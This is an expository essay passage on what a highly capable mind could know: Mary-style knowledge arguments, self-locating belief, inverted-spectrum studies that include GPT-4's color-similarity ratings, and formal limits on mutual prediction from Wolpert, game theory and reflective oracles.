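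He also tried to explain why this is so hard to believe. To find out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the season, you have to collect and compare a good deal of information. On his later view, experience gives you equally complicated information about what is happening inside you, but all at once. Because this information comes so easily, it seems to be about a simple quality that physics has left out.

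Jackson argues that a deduction exists, but he does not produce it. A dualist who thinks that nonphysical qualities affect the brain will also reject his account of the causes. So whether a highly capable mind could work out what red is like by reasoning alone depends on whether physicalism is true and, if it is, on whether Loar's or the later Jackson's version is right.

### Deducing a state and entering it

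Mary might also use her knowledge to change her own brain. Alter's *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* discusses RoboMary, Dennett's robot version of Mary, whose color system is locked so that it registers only shades of gray. She looks at a tomato and notes the thousands of settings this produces in her. Using a model of herself, she calculates which settings an unlocked system would have produced and adjusts her own to match. She has never experienced red, but she is now in the state that seeing red would have left her in, so she knows what seeing red is like.

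Alter says that RoboMary cheats because she uses her knowledge of physics to put herself into the state of someone who knows what an experience is like, instead of deducing what it is like. You could learn that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees by proving it from Euclid's axioms, or by using a future neuroscientist's device that puts your brain into the state of someone who already knows it. You would know the same thing either way, but only the proof is a deduction. Dennett replied that it is extravagant to distinguish pure deduction from other kinds of "knowledgeable self-enlightenment".

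Alter seems right about the Mary argument, which concerns whether the facts about red follow from physics. RoboMary does not show that they do. But a mind that only wants to know what red is like has no reason to care how it finds out, except that the methods have different requirements. Deduction takes information and computing power. Entering a state takes a body capable of that state, which a mind with unlimited computing power could still lack.

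A highly capable mind would not need to see anything red to know what seeing red is like. Jackson came to think that false memory traces would be enough. Alter agrees, and cites Dennett's character Swamp Mary. A bolt of lightning happens to rearrange her brain into exactly the state that seeing her first red rose would have produced.

Having had similar experiences also helps someone know what a new one is like. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could supply the missing shade, and Alter thinks this could be a real deduction from what the person knows about the neighboring shades. Paul Churchland went further, using a model of how nerve cells process color to predict afterimages in colors that no surface ever shows, including a yellow as dark as pitch black. But someone who has never seen yellow could not use that prediction to imagine the color.

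To learn what it is like to be a bat, a mind would need a detailed description of the bat's brain as it hears an echo, and hardware that reproduces whatever in that brain matters for experience. As with the octopus, it might not know what matters. A mind that turned itself entirely into a bat would have a bat's experiences but would be unable to wonder about them, so it would have to turn back with a memory that still meant something to a mind without sonar. Nagel's remark about gradual transformation suggests that this might not work. The mind could instead add sonar to itself, but then it would learn what it is like to be a highly capable mind with sonar, which may be quite different from being a bat.

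### Another's experience or a copy

Even if the procedure worked perfectly, the resulting experience would be the mind's own. But a copy of another's experience may be enough to know what the original is like. If you follow your neighbor's cake recipe exactly, you know what her cake tastes like without eating it. Nagel's account allows for this because it treats a point of view as a type, and two individuals can have experiences of the same type.

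The comparison assumes that the recipe determines the taste. Martine Nida-Rümelin described Marianna, a woman who, like Mary, grows up in black-and-white surroundings. Before she goes outside, she spends time among abstract paintings and colored furniture, but sees nothing whose usual color she knows. She is now familiar with red, blue, green and yellow, but if you show her a slide in each color, she cannot say which one looks the way a clear sky looks to other people, and she may guess red.

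A mind that had given itself an experience would be in Marianna's position unless it had reason to think that the same brain state feels the same to others. Hyslop's principle that like causes have like effects would provide a reason, as it did for believing that others feel anything. That reason weakens the more the copy differs from the original in materials and organization.

Yetter-Chappell, in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, argues that if physicalism is true, a mind with a different design would not have to guess which physical process a feeling is. She describes a computer with two kinds of files. One kind describes the computer's internal states, and the other contains the states themselves, much as a pair of quotation marks contains the word it is about. With the right wiring, the computer could match a state in one file to its description in another. If a conscious mind worked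 this way and the states were experiences, it would know at once, without any experiment, which physical process each feeling was.

On her view, the gap we find between physical facts and experience comes from our psychology, and an ideal reasoner need not find it. Most physicalists would disagree. In a 2009 survey, 66% of the 138 philosophers of mind who denied that zombies are possible still thought them conceivable.

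A dualist will say that the wiring merely makes the mind believe in an identity that does not hold. The mind would also still need to have an experience to form its concept of it, since the concept contains an instance of the experience. Once the mind had the feeling, the design would remove Marianna's uncertainty about which feeling goes with which brain process.

### Knowing which one you are

A mind could know everything about everyone in the world and still not know which of them it was. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the American philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip around the counter, until Perry realized that the sugar was coming from his own cart.

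John Perry believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened his own sack only when he thought, "I am making a mess." He argued that no description can replace the word "I" in explaining what he did. The thought that John Perry was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry. "Now" is just as hard to replace. A professor may know all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but get up only when he thinks that it starts now.

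David Lewis described an extreme case in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods live in the same world and know every objective truth about it. They know that one god lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from.

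Laplace's intellect, with its complete inventory of the world, might have the same trouble. A highly capable mind rarely would, because it gets its evidence through its own senses in a particular place. It would have this trouble only if something else had exactly the same evidence. Suppose two identical copies of the mind wake up in identical windowless rooms, one in Oslo and one in Lima. Each can know that there is a copy in each city, but it can't work out which copy it is without new evidence, which it could get by going outside.

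Lewis concluded that some knowledge is not knowledge of what the world is like. Knowing that you are the god with the thunderbolts means ascribing a property to yourself, and you can know every truth about the world without doing so. Robert Stalnaker disagreed, because he thought that a world in which the gods had traded places would be a different world. A god who does not know which god he is would then not know which world he lives in. On that view he is missing an ordinary truth, and Lewis was wrong to suppose that he knew them all.

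Perry later applied the idea to Mary. He compared her thought on seeing the sky, that having blue experiences is like *this*, to the thought "today is Sunday", which can be news to you without being a new fact about the calendar. Stalnaker replied that the comparison fits Marianna when she finally sees which color the sky is, but does not explain how either woman came to know what blue is like in the first place.

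### Whether God could know it

In *Against Omniscience* (1985), Patrick Grim used Perry's shopper to argue that no omniscient being exists. Other people can know that you are making a mess, or that the person by the sugar is. But according to Grim, when you think "I am making a mess", you know something different, which nobody else can know. An omniscient being would have to know everything that anyone knows, so no being other than you is omniscient. The same argument applied to anyone else who has made a mess rules you out too.

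The usual reply is that you and God know the same truth in different ways. Perry himself distinguished what a person believes from the state of mind in which he believes it. You and a bystander can believe the same thing about the sugar, but only you are in the state of mind that leads you to straighten the sack. On this view, God can know every truth, which is all that omniscience requires. Stephan Torre instead defended omniscience using Lewis's account. If self-knowledge consists in ascribing properties, God can ascribe his own properties to himself and yours to you. Either reply seems to preserve omniscience as knowledge of every truth, though neither puts God in your position.

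Linda Zagzebski thinks that God must know creatures' experiences more intimately than that. She argues that an omniscient God would have "omnisubjectivity", a perfect grasp of every creature's conscious states from that creature's own point of view. She models this on human empathy. When you empathize with a frightened friend, you feel something like her fear while remaining aware that the fear is hers. God's empathy would be complete and exact, and would cover every conscious creature, including bats.

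But your friend's fear does not include this awareness that the fear belongs to someone else. She is simply afraid, and unlike God, she may have no idea how things will turn out. William Mander argued that God could know what it is like to be you only if your experiences were part of God's own, broader experience. God would then have your experiences themselves rather than copies, but many believers will not accept that their minds are parts of God's.

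David Blumenfeld argued in 1978 that nobody can fully understand fear without having felt it, and that an omnipotent being has nothing to fear. Alter suggested that God could learn about fear indirectly, for instance from false memory traces of the kind that would help Mary. Yujin Nagasawa replied that Alter's proposals conflict with traditional beliefs about God, and false memories do seem hard to reconcile with those beliefs. The problem is less serious for a highly capable mind that has feelings at all, because many things could harm it.

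Nagasawa also used theology to argue against Nagel. Thomas Aquinas held that God can be omnipotent without being able to do the impossible. If only a creature sufficiently like a bat can know what it is like to be one, then a mind unlike a bat's cannot possibly know this, even if it knows all of physics. Its failure to know would therefore not show that anything about the bat is nonphysical. Nagasawa ended up defending a form of physicalism on which everything in the world is physical, but even a complete physical theory leaves out some physical facts.

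## Comparing one person's experience with another's

Marianna needed some reason to think that the sky looks to other people the way it looks to her. John Locke raised the same doubt in 1690, using a violet and a marigold. Suppose a violet looked to you the way a marigold looks to your neighbor, and a marigold looked to you the way a violet looks to your neighbor. You both learned the word "yellow" from things like marigolds, so you would both call marigolds yellow, and neither of you would notice the difference. Philosophers call this the inverted spectrum and usually describe it using red and green.

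Unlike a zombie, an inverted neighbor has experiences, and the only doubt is which ones. She may also differ from you physically, in her eyes or brain, so a highly capable mind could have more evidence than it had with zombies.

### Whether an inversion would show

One reply is that people's comparisons of colors would reveal an inversion. Researchers map these comparisons by asking people which of two colors looks more like a third, then plotting the colors as points, with similar ones close together. The resulting map is called a color space, and several works, including *Neurophenomenal Structuralism*, start from one. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) points out that the hues form a circle in this space, although wavelengths of light form a line. Violet, for example, looks rather like red, although they are at opposite ends of the rainbow.

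Let f(x) be the color your neighbor experiences where you experience x, and let d be the distance between two colors on the map. Her comparisons will agree with yours only if

d(f(x), f(y)) = d(x, y)

for every pair of colors x and y. A space that allows such a swap is symmetrical, like a butterfly whose left wing you can exchange for its right. Color space seems to be lopsided. The most vivid yellow, for instance, is much lighter than the most vivid blue. If your neighbor had those two hues swapped, she would say that a lemon looks darker than a blue glass bottle. Red and green are closer in lightness, so that swap would be harder to catch, though other irregularities might still expose it.

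The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker replied that even if our color space is lopsided, other creatures could have a symmetrical one. Two of them could have inverted color experiences relative to each other and still agree about every comparison between colors. If so, the relations between their experiences do not determine what those experiences are like. It would be strange if such relations did determine this for us only because our color space is uneven.

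The structural reply also covers only rearrangements of colors you already know. When a singer moves a tune up by three notes, every note changes but the intervals stay the same. Your neighbor's colors might all differ from yours in this way, and the lopsidedness of the color space would not rule that out. The philosopher Keith Allen similarly argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that if I see red differently from you, I may see every other color differently too, while the structure stays the same.

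Some structuralists would reject the comparison with a tune. A note has a pitch whether or not anyone plays the others, but they deny that red has a quality of its own apart from its relations. According to Nautilus' *Is the Hard Problem Really So Hard?*, the philosopher Kristjan Loorits and the psychologist Nao Tsuchiya think such qualities seem intrinsic only because we don't examine them further. If they are right, two people whose experiences match in every relation have the same experiences. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch thinks some qualities can't be accounted for in terms of relations, according to Infobae's *Nuevas técnicas permiten analizar la estructura de las experiencias conscientes* (2026). Both sides expect people to make the same color comparisons, so no experiment on those comparisons can decide between them.

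### Matching colors without their names

Experiments can still look for the inversions that would change the structure. In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked 426 people with typical color vision and 257 color-blind people to rate how different the two colors in a pair looked. Most of the color-blind participants probably had trouble with red and green. The study's 93 colors make 4,371 pairs, counting each color paired with itself. Nobody rated more than 162 of these, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time.

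The usual way to compare two sets of ratings is to check whether the pairs that one group finds similar are also similar for the other group. But this takes for granted that a red patch corresponds to the same experience in both groups. Kawakita and colleagues removed the labels and had an algorithm look for the best match using only the distances within each group. It searches for the matching Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

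Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D_ij is how different the first group finds colors i and j, and D′_kl is how different the second group finds colors k and l. Γ_ik is how strongly the algorithm pairs the first group's color i with the second group's color k. The sum is small when pairs of similar colors in one group are matched with pairs of similar colors in the other. Minimizing it is like sliding one unlabeled star map over another until the dots line up. If the second group saw tomatoes the way the first sees grass, and color space is asymmetrical enough, the algorithm should match the second group's red with the first group's green.

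The researchers then put the labels back to see how often the algorithm had matched a color with itself. They repeated each comparison with 20 random draws of participants, and these are the averages:

| Groups compared | Same color ranked first | Same color in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Color-blind with color-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with color-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
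| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The colors of one typical group matched those of another, red to red and green to green. This is evidence against an inversion shared by most of one group, though nobody expected one. Typical and color-blind groups did not match, even though their ratings were clearly correlated (0.66 in one example). Color-blind participants rated reds and greens as similar, and Kawakita and colleagues think this local difference was probably enough to prevent a match.

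They also conjecture that people whose structures do not match must have different experiences. This is plausible for red and green but less clear for blue, because a mismatch between two whole maps does not show that every color on them differs. Someone who confuses red with green might still see a clear sky exactly as you do, unless the stricter structuralists are right that a change to one color changes them all.

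### Differences between individuals

The inverted spectrum worry was about you and your neighbor, and averages over 128 people can hide an unusual individual. Nida-Rümelin, who invented Marianna, described how a real inversion might come about. Some cones in the eye respond best to longer wavelengths and others to middle ones. In one kind of red-green color blindness, both types of cone contain the long-wave pigment, and in another kind both contain the middle-wave pigment. Someone who inherited both abnormalities would have the two pigments swapped and could tell red from green as well as anyone. By one genetic estimate, about 14 men in 10,000 inherit both.

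Tomatoes might look green to such a man, depending on how his brain developed. His colors may be inverted if his brain interprets a cone's signal according to the type of cone, but normal if it learns what each cone responds to. Nobody has confirmed a case, and a group of 128 people would probably contain none.

Kawakita and colleagues estimate that one person would have to make more than 4,000 ratings before anyone could reliably align that person's colors with another's. The University of Tokyo, where some of the team work, announced plans for a follow-up on individuals. Other researchers have compared individuals by simpler methods. Zimnicki and Rogers had people compare 58 colors three at a time and built a separate map for each person, which predicted that person's remaining judgments better than other people's maps did. Moore, Romney and Hsia (2000), in *Shared cognitive representations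 of perceptual and semantic structures of basic colors*, used only eight colors and still found reliable differences between individuals. Their participants were 41 Mandarin-speaking women in Taiwan and 35 English-speaking women in the United States, and the two language groups had similar structures overall.

If structures that don't match mean different experiences, few people see colors in exactly the same way. Infobae reports that Tsuchiya, who worked on the 93-color study, now describes intermediate cases between typical and color-blind vision. A highly capable mind could map each person's colors in as much detail as that person was patient enough to allow, and would probably find many small differences. It could also find any inversion that changed the structure.

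### A language model with human-like color judgments

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), some of the same researchers gave the rating task to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. They described each color only by its hex code, the six characters that web designers use to specify a color. The algorithm matched 91.4% of GPT-4's colors with the same color in the ratings of people with typical vision. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 11.8%. Two standard formulas for the distance between colors reached only 5.4% and 4.3%, so GPT-4 was not simply calculating with one of them.

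Noise probably explains why GPT-4 appears to match people better than they match each other. The comparison with GPT-4 used average ratings from all 426 typical participants, which are less noisy than averages over 128 people.

These figures describe a model more than three years old, and later tests have measured somewhat different things. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026), people and models that combine vision with language picked the color that goes with a word. The models did well with bananas, pumpkins and pigs, but some picked blue for "apple", while people overwhelmingly chose red. The models generally got the broad color category right more often than the particular shade. Xu (2025), in *Probing the Representational Geometry of Color Qualia*, compared the internal workings of vision models with brain scans. Nearly all the models more closely resembled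 the brains of people who were just looking at colors than those of people who also had to report on them.

Kawakita and colleagues treat matching structure as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and they do not think that GPT-4 sees colors. Someone blind from birth can learn in conversation that orange lies between red and yellow, and GPT-4 could have learned it from text, so its ratings are as weak a sign of experience as a chatbot's report of sadness.

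The result also raises a question about the human ratings, because people have grown up hearing about colors too. The neuroscientist Lucia Melloni worries that similarity ratings may measure memory instead of experience. Her team has compared colors that participants consciously saw with colors they registered without awareness. The conscious colors produced an orderly map and the others a chaotic one. Zefan Zheng, a member of the team, takes this to mean that only conscious perception produces orderly maps. That may be true of people looking at colored patches, but GPT-4's map was also very orderly, so it can't be true in general unless GPT-4 was conscious.

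A structuralist can reply that comparisons among 93 colors are a small part of the structure of an experience. People also associate red with warmth and ripeness, and find some sounds more like it than others. Kawakita and colleagues expect each further relation to identify an experience more precisely. But a machine might some day match those relations too, and the structuralist would then have to accept that it sees red or say what else seeing red requires.

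You can infer more about your neighbor, because you have other reasons to think that she sees colors at all. The match then rules out some ways her experience of color could differ from yours. It doesn't rule out the case of the transposed tune, and you would need to know something about her brain to do that.

### Reading color from another brain

Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels, in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, tested whether one person's brain responds to a color as other people's do. According to Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, they scanned 15 people who were looking at shades of red, green and yellow. Because brains differ in shape, they lined them up by mapping which patch of each person's visual cortex responds to which part of the visual field. They then trained a program on the color responses of all but one participant and had it guess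 what color the remaining participant was looking at. It could do this from brain activity alone, in several visual areas.

This is closer to what Hyslop's argument needs than any set of ratings. If like causes have like effects, and your brain responds to a tomato as mine does, then the tomato probably looks the same to both of us. The argument even counts somewhat against the transposed tune, because two people whose colors all differed would have similar brains but different experiences, with nothing to explain the difference.

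But the similarity is rather coarse. A brain scanner averages over many nerve cells in each small block of tissue, and the program had only a few hues to choose from. Two brains could show the same overall pattern yet differ in their finer wiring, which may be what makes one experience different from another. A highly capable mind could compare the wiring too, but it would still have to know which similarities matter. Bartels says we cannot learn from the findings how it feels to see red.

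### Joining two brains

A highly capable mind might try to compare two people's experiences by connecting their brains. Ayer's objection to telepathy was that whatever you felt through it would be your own experience. The philosopher William Hirstein disputes this in *Mindmelding* (2012). He thinks that a conscious experience of color takes place toward the back of the brain, and that its subject is a set of executive processes toward the front, which attend to the experience, think about it and act on it. Normally the front of your brain has access only to the back of your own, but a surgeon could in principle run nerve fibers to it from the back of your neighbor's brain. You would then be aware of the very experience she was having, and it would belong to both of you.

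If the anatomy is right, Ayer's objection fails, because the experience would be yours, as he said, but also your neighbor's. But the anatomy is disputed. If global workspace theory is right, each brain would have to make the content available throughout its own system before its owner was conscious of it. There might then be two experiences with a common cause, which is the situation Ayer described.

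Dennett raised a different problem in *Quining Qualia* (1988). In his thought experiment, a cable feeds your neighbor's visual experience into your brain, and you report with surprise that her sky is yellow. This suggests that her colors are inverted relative to yours. A technician then turns the plug over, and you report that her sky is blue. You can't tell from these reports which orientation of the plug is correct.

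A highly capable mind could choose the setting at which her response to the sky produces your normal response to it. But that choice assumes you and she have the same experience when your brains respond alike, which is what the cable was supposed to test. Hirstein can say that turning the plug doesn't change the experience in her own brain. If so, at one of the two settings you would be badly wrong about an experience you were having, and you could not tell which setting.

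Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins born in British Columbia in 2006, are a real case of joined brains. They are joined at the head, and scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the parts of the brain that relay most signals from the senses to the cortex. In 2011 Susan Dominus wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* about a test in which doctors covered one girl's eyes and flashed a strobe light into her sister's. Electrodes picked up a response over the visual cortex of the girl whose eyes were covered, and the same thing happened when the girls switched roles.

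The better-known stories are anecdotes. Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana doesn't, and their family says Tatiana once tried to scrape it off her tongue while only Krista was eating it. They also say one girl would laugh at the television when only her sister was facing it. The stories fit the anatomy, but there seems to be no published, controlled study of what the twins share. The strobe test shows that a signal crosses between them, but not that it makes either twin see anything.

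Even if every story is true, the location of the bridge makes the case less useful to Hirstein. Signals from the eyes pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, so Tatiana may be receiving signals from Krista's eyes before they have become Krista's experience. In that case, Tatiana would have a second pair of eyes. She could tell us whether a tomato looks the same through both pairs, but she still might not know how it looks to Krista.

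## What a reasoner cannot predict about itself and about other reasoners

You can predict that Krista will reach for the ketchup without knowing what it tastes like to her. Much of knowing a person is being able to predict what she will do, and a highly capable mind should be very good at this. Even du Bois-Reymond granted that Laplace's intellect could predict everything. But there are some predictions that no mind can get right, even in a deterministic world, and they arise when the prediction is part of what is being predicted.

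### The contrary lamp

A forecaster must say by eleven o'clock whether a lamp will be on at noon. The lamp is connected to a microphone through a circuit that keeps it off if she says it will be on, and switches it on if she says it will be off. Her announcement will be wrong even if she knows the circuit perfectly and the world is fully deterministic.

The lamp limits what she can truthfully announce, but she can still predict whether it will come on. If she keeps silent and the circuit then leaves the lamp off, she can correctly predict that it will be off. Even if she has to speak, she can decide to say "off" and know privately that the lamp will come on.

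Some predictions also affect their subject and still come true. Suppose the number of people who go to a beach is always 900 minus half the number forecast. A forecast of 800 brings 500 people, but a forecast of 600 brings 600. A forecaster who knows how people react can look for a number that will still be correct after it is announced. No such forecast exists for the lamp, because it has only two states and the circuit always puts it in the one she didn't name. But if she could announce a probability p that the lamp will be on, and the circuit switched it on with probability 1 − p, a forecast of one half would be exactly right.

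### Wolpert's inference devices

A lamp that could read the forecaster's thoughts would be harder to predict. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), and in a simpler form in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017).

Let U be the set of possible worlds, where each world u is a complete history of the universe that the laws of physics allow. The forecaster and her instruments are part of that history, so it settles both what she sets out to find and what she concludes. Wolpert therefore defines an inference device as a pair of functions on U:

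- X(u), the setup, which covers the question she considers and everything she has told her instruments
- Y(u), the answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no, with each occurring in at least one world

Now take some quantity Γ(u), such as the weather at noon. The device infers Γ if for every possible value γ there is a setup x such that, in every world where X(u) = x,

Y(u) = 1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ

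In other words, for each question of the form "Is it γ?", some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer. The definition doesn't specify the order of events, so it covers observing and remembering as well as predicting.

Wolpert gives an example with only three worlds, which we can read as a weather forecast:

| World | Setup | Answer | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
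| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

To predict whether it will be cloudy, the device can use setup 1, which gives the right answer in both a and c. To predict whether it will be clear, it can use setup 2, which occurs only in world b, where "no" is correct. A device stuck on "no" may not seem to have predicted anything, and Wolpert agrees that his definition gives credit for answers that are right by accident. This makes his impossibility results stronger, since even a device that gets such credit will fail.

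Let Γ be the opposite of the device's own answer, so that Γ(u) = −Y(u). To infer Γ, the device needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to 1?". In every world with that setup, we would have

Y(u) = 1 exactly when −Y(u) = 1

But −Y(u) = 1 means that Y(u) = −1. At least one world has that setup, and in that world the answer would have to be yes exactly when it was no, which is impossible. So no device infers the opposite of its own answer.

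We can turn this into a question about the future. In some of the states the world could be in at eleven o'clock, Laplace's intellect is thinking "yes". The laws of physics take each of these states to a state at noon, and these noon states form a set. Early in the morning, we ask the intellect whether the world at noon will be outside that set. If it is thinking "yes" at eleven, the world will be inside the set. If it is thinking "no", the world will be outside, provided the laws never lead two different states to the same one. Both answers are wrong, and keeping quiet doesn't help, because the thought alone determines whether the world ends up in the set.

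Wolpert points out that a predictor's conclusion would still be unreliable even if you loaded the correct answer into its program. The result holds in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and for devices more powerful than any computer. A second device might well infer what the first one can't. But if you treat the two as a single device with one final answer, they cannot infer the opposite of that answer.

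### Two devices that predict each other

Suppose you ask Bob whether Alice will be thinking "yes" at eleven, and ask Alice whether Bob will be thinking "no" at eleven. If each is thinking their own answer at eleven, Bob is right only if the answers match and Alice is right only if they differ, so one of them must be wrong, however clever they are.

Wolpert proved that two devices cannot infer each other if they are distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. For example, if Alice and Bob are distinguishable, setting up Bob in some way never restricts how you can set up Alice.

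The proof is by contradiction. If Bob can infer Alice's answer, one of his setups guarantees that his answer matches hers (the question is whether she is thinking "yes"), and another guarantees that it is the opposite (the question is whether she is thinking "no"). If Alice can infer Bob's answer, she also has a matching setup and an opposite one. Because the devices are distinguishable, there is a world in which Bob has his matching setup and Alice has her opposite one, so their answers would have to be both the same and different.

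Without the condition, both can succeed. For example, if a referee always asks Bob and Alice the same kind of question, either whether the other is thinking "yes" or whether the other is thinking "no", they can both be right every time. This is because the combination that defeats them, where one is asked about "yes" and the other about "no", never comes up.

Adding probabilities weakens the theorem considerably. Wolpert constructs two distinguishable devices that infer each other almost perfectly, because the combinations of setups that prevent perfect inference are possible but very rare. The limit returns if the two setups are statistically independent. On a scale where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is always right, the product of the two devices' accuracies is at most 1/4 when each device has two equally likely setups. Both could then have an accuracy of 1/2, meaning they are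 right three times out of four. If Bob is always right, Alice can only guess, because whichever setup she has, his answer is as likely to match hers as to differ.

### How much this matters in practice

Wolpert says that these limits are often irrelevant, because we usually want to know about particular things, and some possible device can infer any one quantity. His theorems don't prevent an astronomer from predicting an eclipse, since the moon doesn't respond to what she thinks. Where the world does respond, a forecaster can often allow for the response, as with the beach. Wolpert rejects an older claim that no prediction can take account of its own effect on the people who hear it, because engineers already do this using control theory, which deals with feedback.

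The theorem about pairs also allows one-sided prediction. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. A highly capable mind might be that one, able to predict every human being while no human being could predict it. Telling people its predictions could make them false, because a contrary person, like the lamp, could do the opposite of what was predicted. The mind could avoid this by keeping its predictions to itself.

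The difficulty becomes serious when something with a stake in the matter can anticipate the mind's answer and act against it. An opponent could plausibly predict the mind's actions as well as the far-fetched lamp that reads thoughts.

### Rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If you know what your opponent is about to show, you win. When each player tries to predict the other by reasoning about the other's reasoning, they may go on forever, like Vizzini in *The Princess Bride* trying to work out which cup Westley has poisoned.

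Game theorists call a set of strategies a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Two players at an equilibrium could stay there, but the definition doesn't settle whether they could learn to reach it by watching each other.

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) proves that in some games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whichever learning rule they use. A player is perfectly rational if she chooses the best plan given her predictions. When she acts on a prediction, her opponent sees her move and may change what he does next, which makes her prediction wrong. The paper shows that this keeps happening,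 so for some fraction of the time the predicted probability of a move differs substantially from the real one.

Two rational players can't always predict each other, as the game of matching pennies shows. Each player shows heads or tails, and one wants the coins to match while the other wants them to differ. A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. If a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, is added to each payoff, the probability of an exact tie is zero, so each player has a definite best move. Suppose the players have also learned to predict each other. The player who wants the coins to differ foresees the other's choice and shows the opposite side, but the other foresees that too and switches. They therefore can't both predict correctly and make their best moves.

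The theorem applies to players who learn only from each other's moves. A highly capable mind could learn in other ways, such as studying its opponent's brain to discover the payoffs. Two such minds studying each other would be in the position of Bob and Alice. The theorem also assumes that both players are rational, and many opponents are not. For example, someone who nearly always picks rock in rock, paper, scissors is easy to predict and beat.

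### Beliefs about beliefs

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a limit that has nothing to do with payoffs or learning. They use the word "assume" in a special sense. What Bob assumes about Ann is the strongest thing he believes about her, from which all his other beliefs about her follow. They then show that this situation is impossible:

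*Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.*

If Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong, then what she takes Bob to assume is true, so she should think that his assumption is right. If she doesn't, then what she takes him to assume is false, so she should think that his assumption is wrong. Either way, she contradicts herself. The paradox resembles Bertrand Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves.

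The formal result is that any model listing the states of mind Ann and Bob might be in is incomplete. The players can use ordinary logic to make some statement about each other that neither of them assumes in any listed state. Even a theorist with unlimited memory couldn't make a list that covers every assumption the players could state.

This result also depends on how the problem is set up. In these models, beliefs don't come in degrees, Ann is never wrong about what she herself believes, and the language includes negation. Brandenburger and Keisler showed that complete models exist if negation is removed. Their paradox also doesn't prevent Ann from predicting what Bob will have for lunch, because her list of possible Bobs only has to include the real one, not every possible one.

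### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved in 1993 that something like this is enough. In their theorem, players repeat a game in which they can see each other's moves. Each player makes her best reply to what she believes, and her beliefs give some credence, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. Kalai and Lehrer called this credence a grain of truth. Such players eventually learn to predict each other, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. Without the grain of truth they may never learn, because no evidence can raise a credence of zero.

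Giving every player a grain of truth at once is surprisingly hard. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose they play repeatedly, and each considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, then always defect". Whatever credences a player gives these strategies, her best reply has the same form, so each player's list includes the strategy the other will actually use.

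*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that this fails if you add tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move, because the best reply to the longer list is no longer on it. This is typical, since a reasoner who considers every member of a class usually has to be more powerful than all of them. For example, no computer program can predict every computer program, because someone could write one that runs the predictor on itself and then, like the contrary lamp, does the opposite of what was predicted.

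Their solution uses chance, as the forecast of one half did for the lamp. They imagine a source of answers, which they call a reflective oracle, that programs can consult while they run. You give it a program and a number p, and ask whether the program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The program may consult the same oracle, so the oracle has to answer questions about the effects of its own answers. It must say yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

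Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 0 if the oracle says yes and 1 if it says no. If the oracle says yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, the program is more likely to output 1, so the oracle should always say yes, which would make q equal to 1. If q is above 1/2, the oracle should always say no, which would make q equal to 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and that is the one case in which the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

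Leike and colleagues consider the class of all strategies that a program with access to this oracle can carry out. This class contains every computable strategy, as well as the best reply of a player who gives some credence to every strategy in the class. A player can therefore give some credence to the possibility that her opponent reasons just as she does, with equal power.

The 2016 work mainly concerned games whose rules the players don't know. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), it did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the game. (Leike and Taylor worked on both papers.) The 2025 paper proves that players with beliefs over this class come close to equilibrium in a repeated game that they know. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about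 the current round end up choosing heads or tails with nearly even odds.

Each player has then learned everything there is to learn about the other's strategy. Their credence about the other's next move is accurate, but it is close to one half, so neither can predict which side of the coin will come next.

The result doesn't refute Foster and Young, because it doesn't allow one of their assumptions. They let the payoffs vary by arbitrary real numbers, which gives exact ties a probability of zero. Wyeth and colleagues require payoffs that a computer could calculate. The oracle also has some freedom to choose outputs for programs that never finish running, which gives it enough influence over the players' expectations to make heads and tails worth exactly the same.

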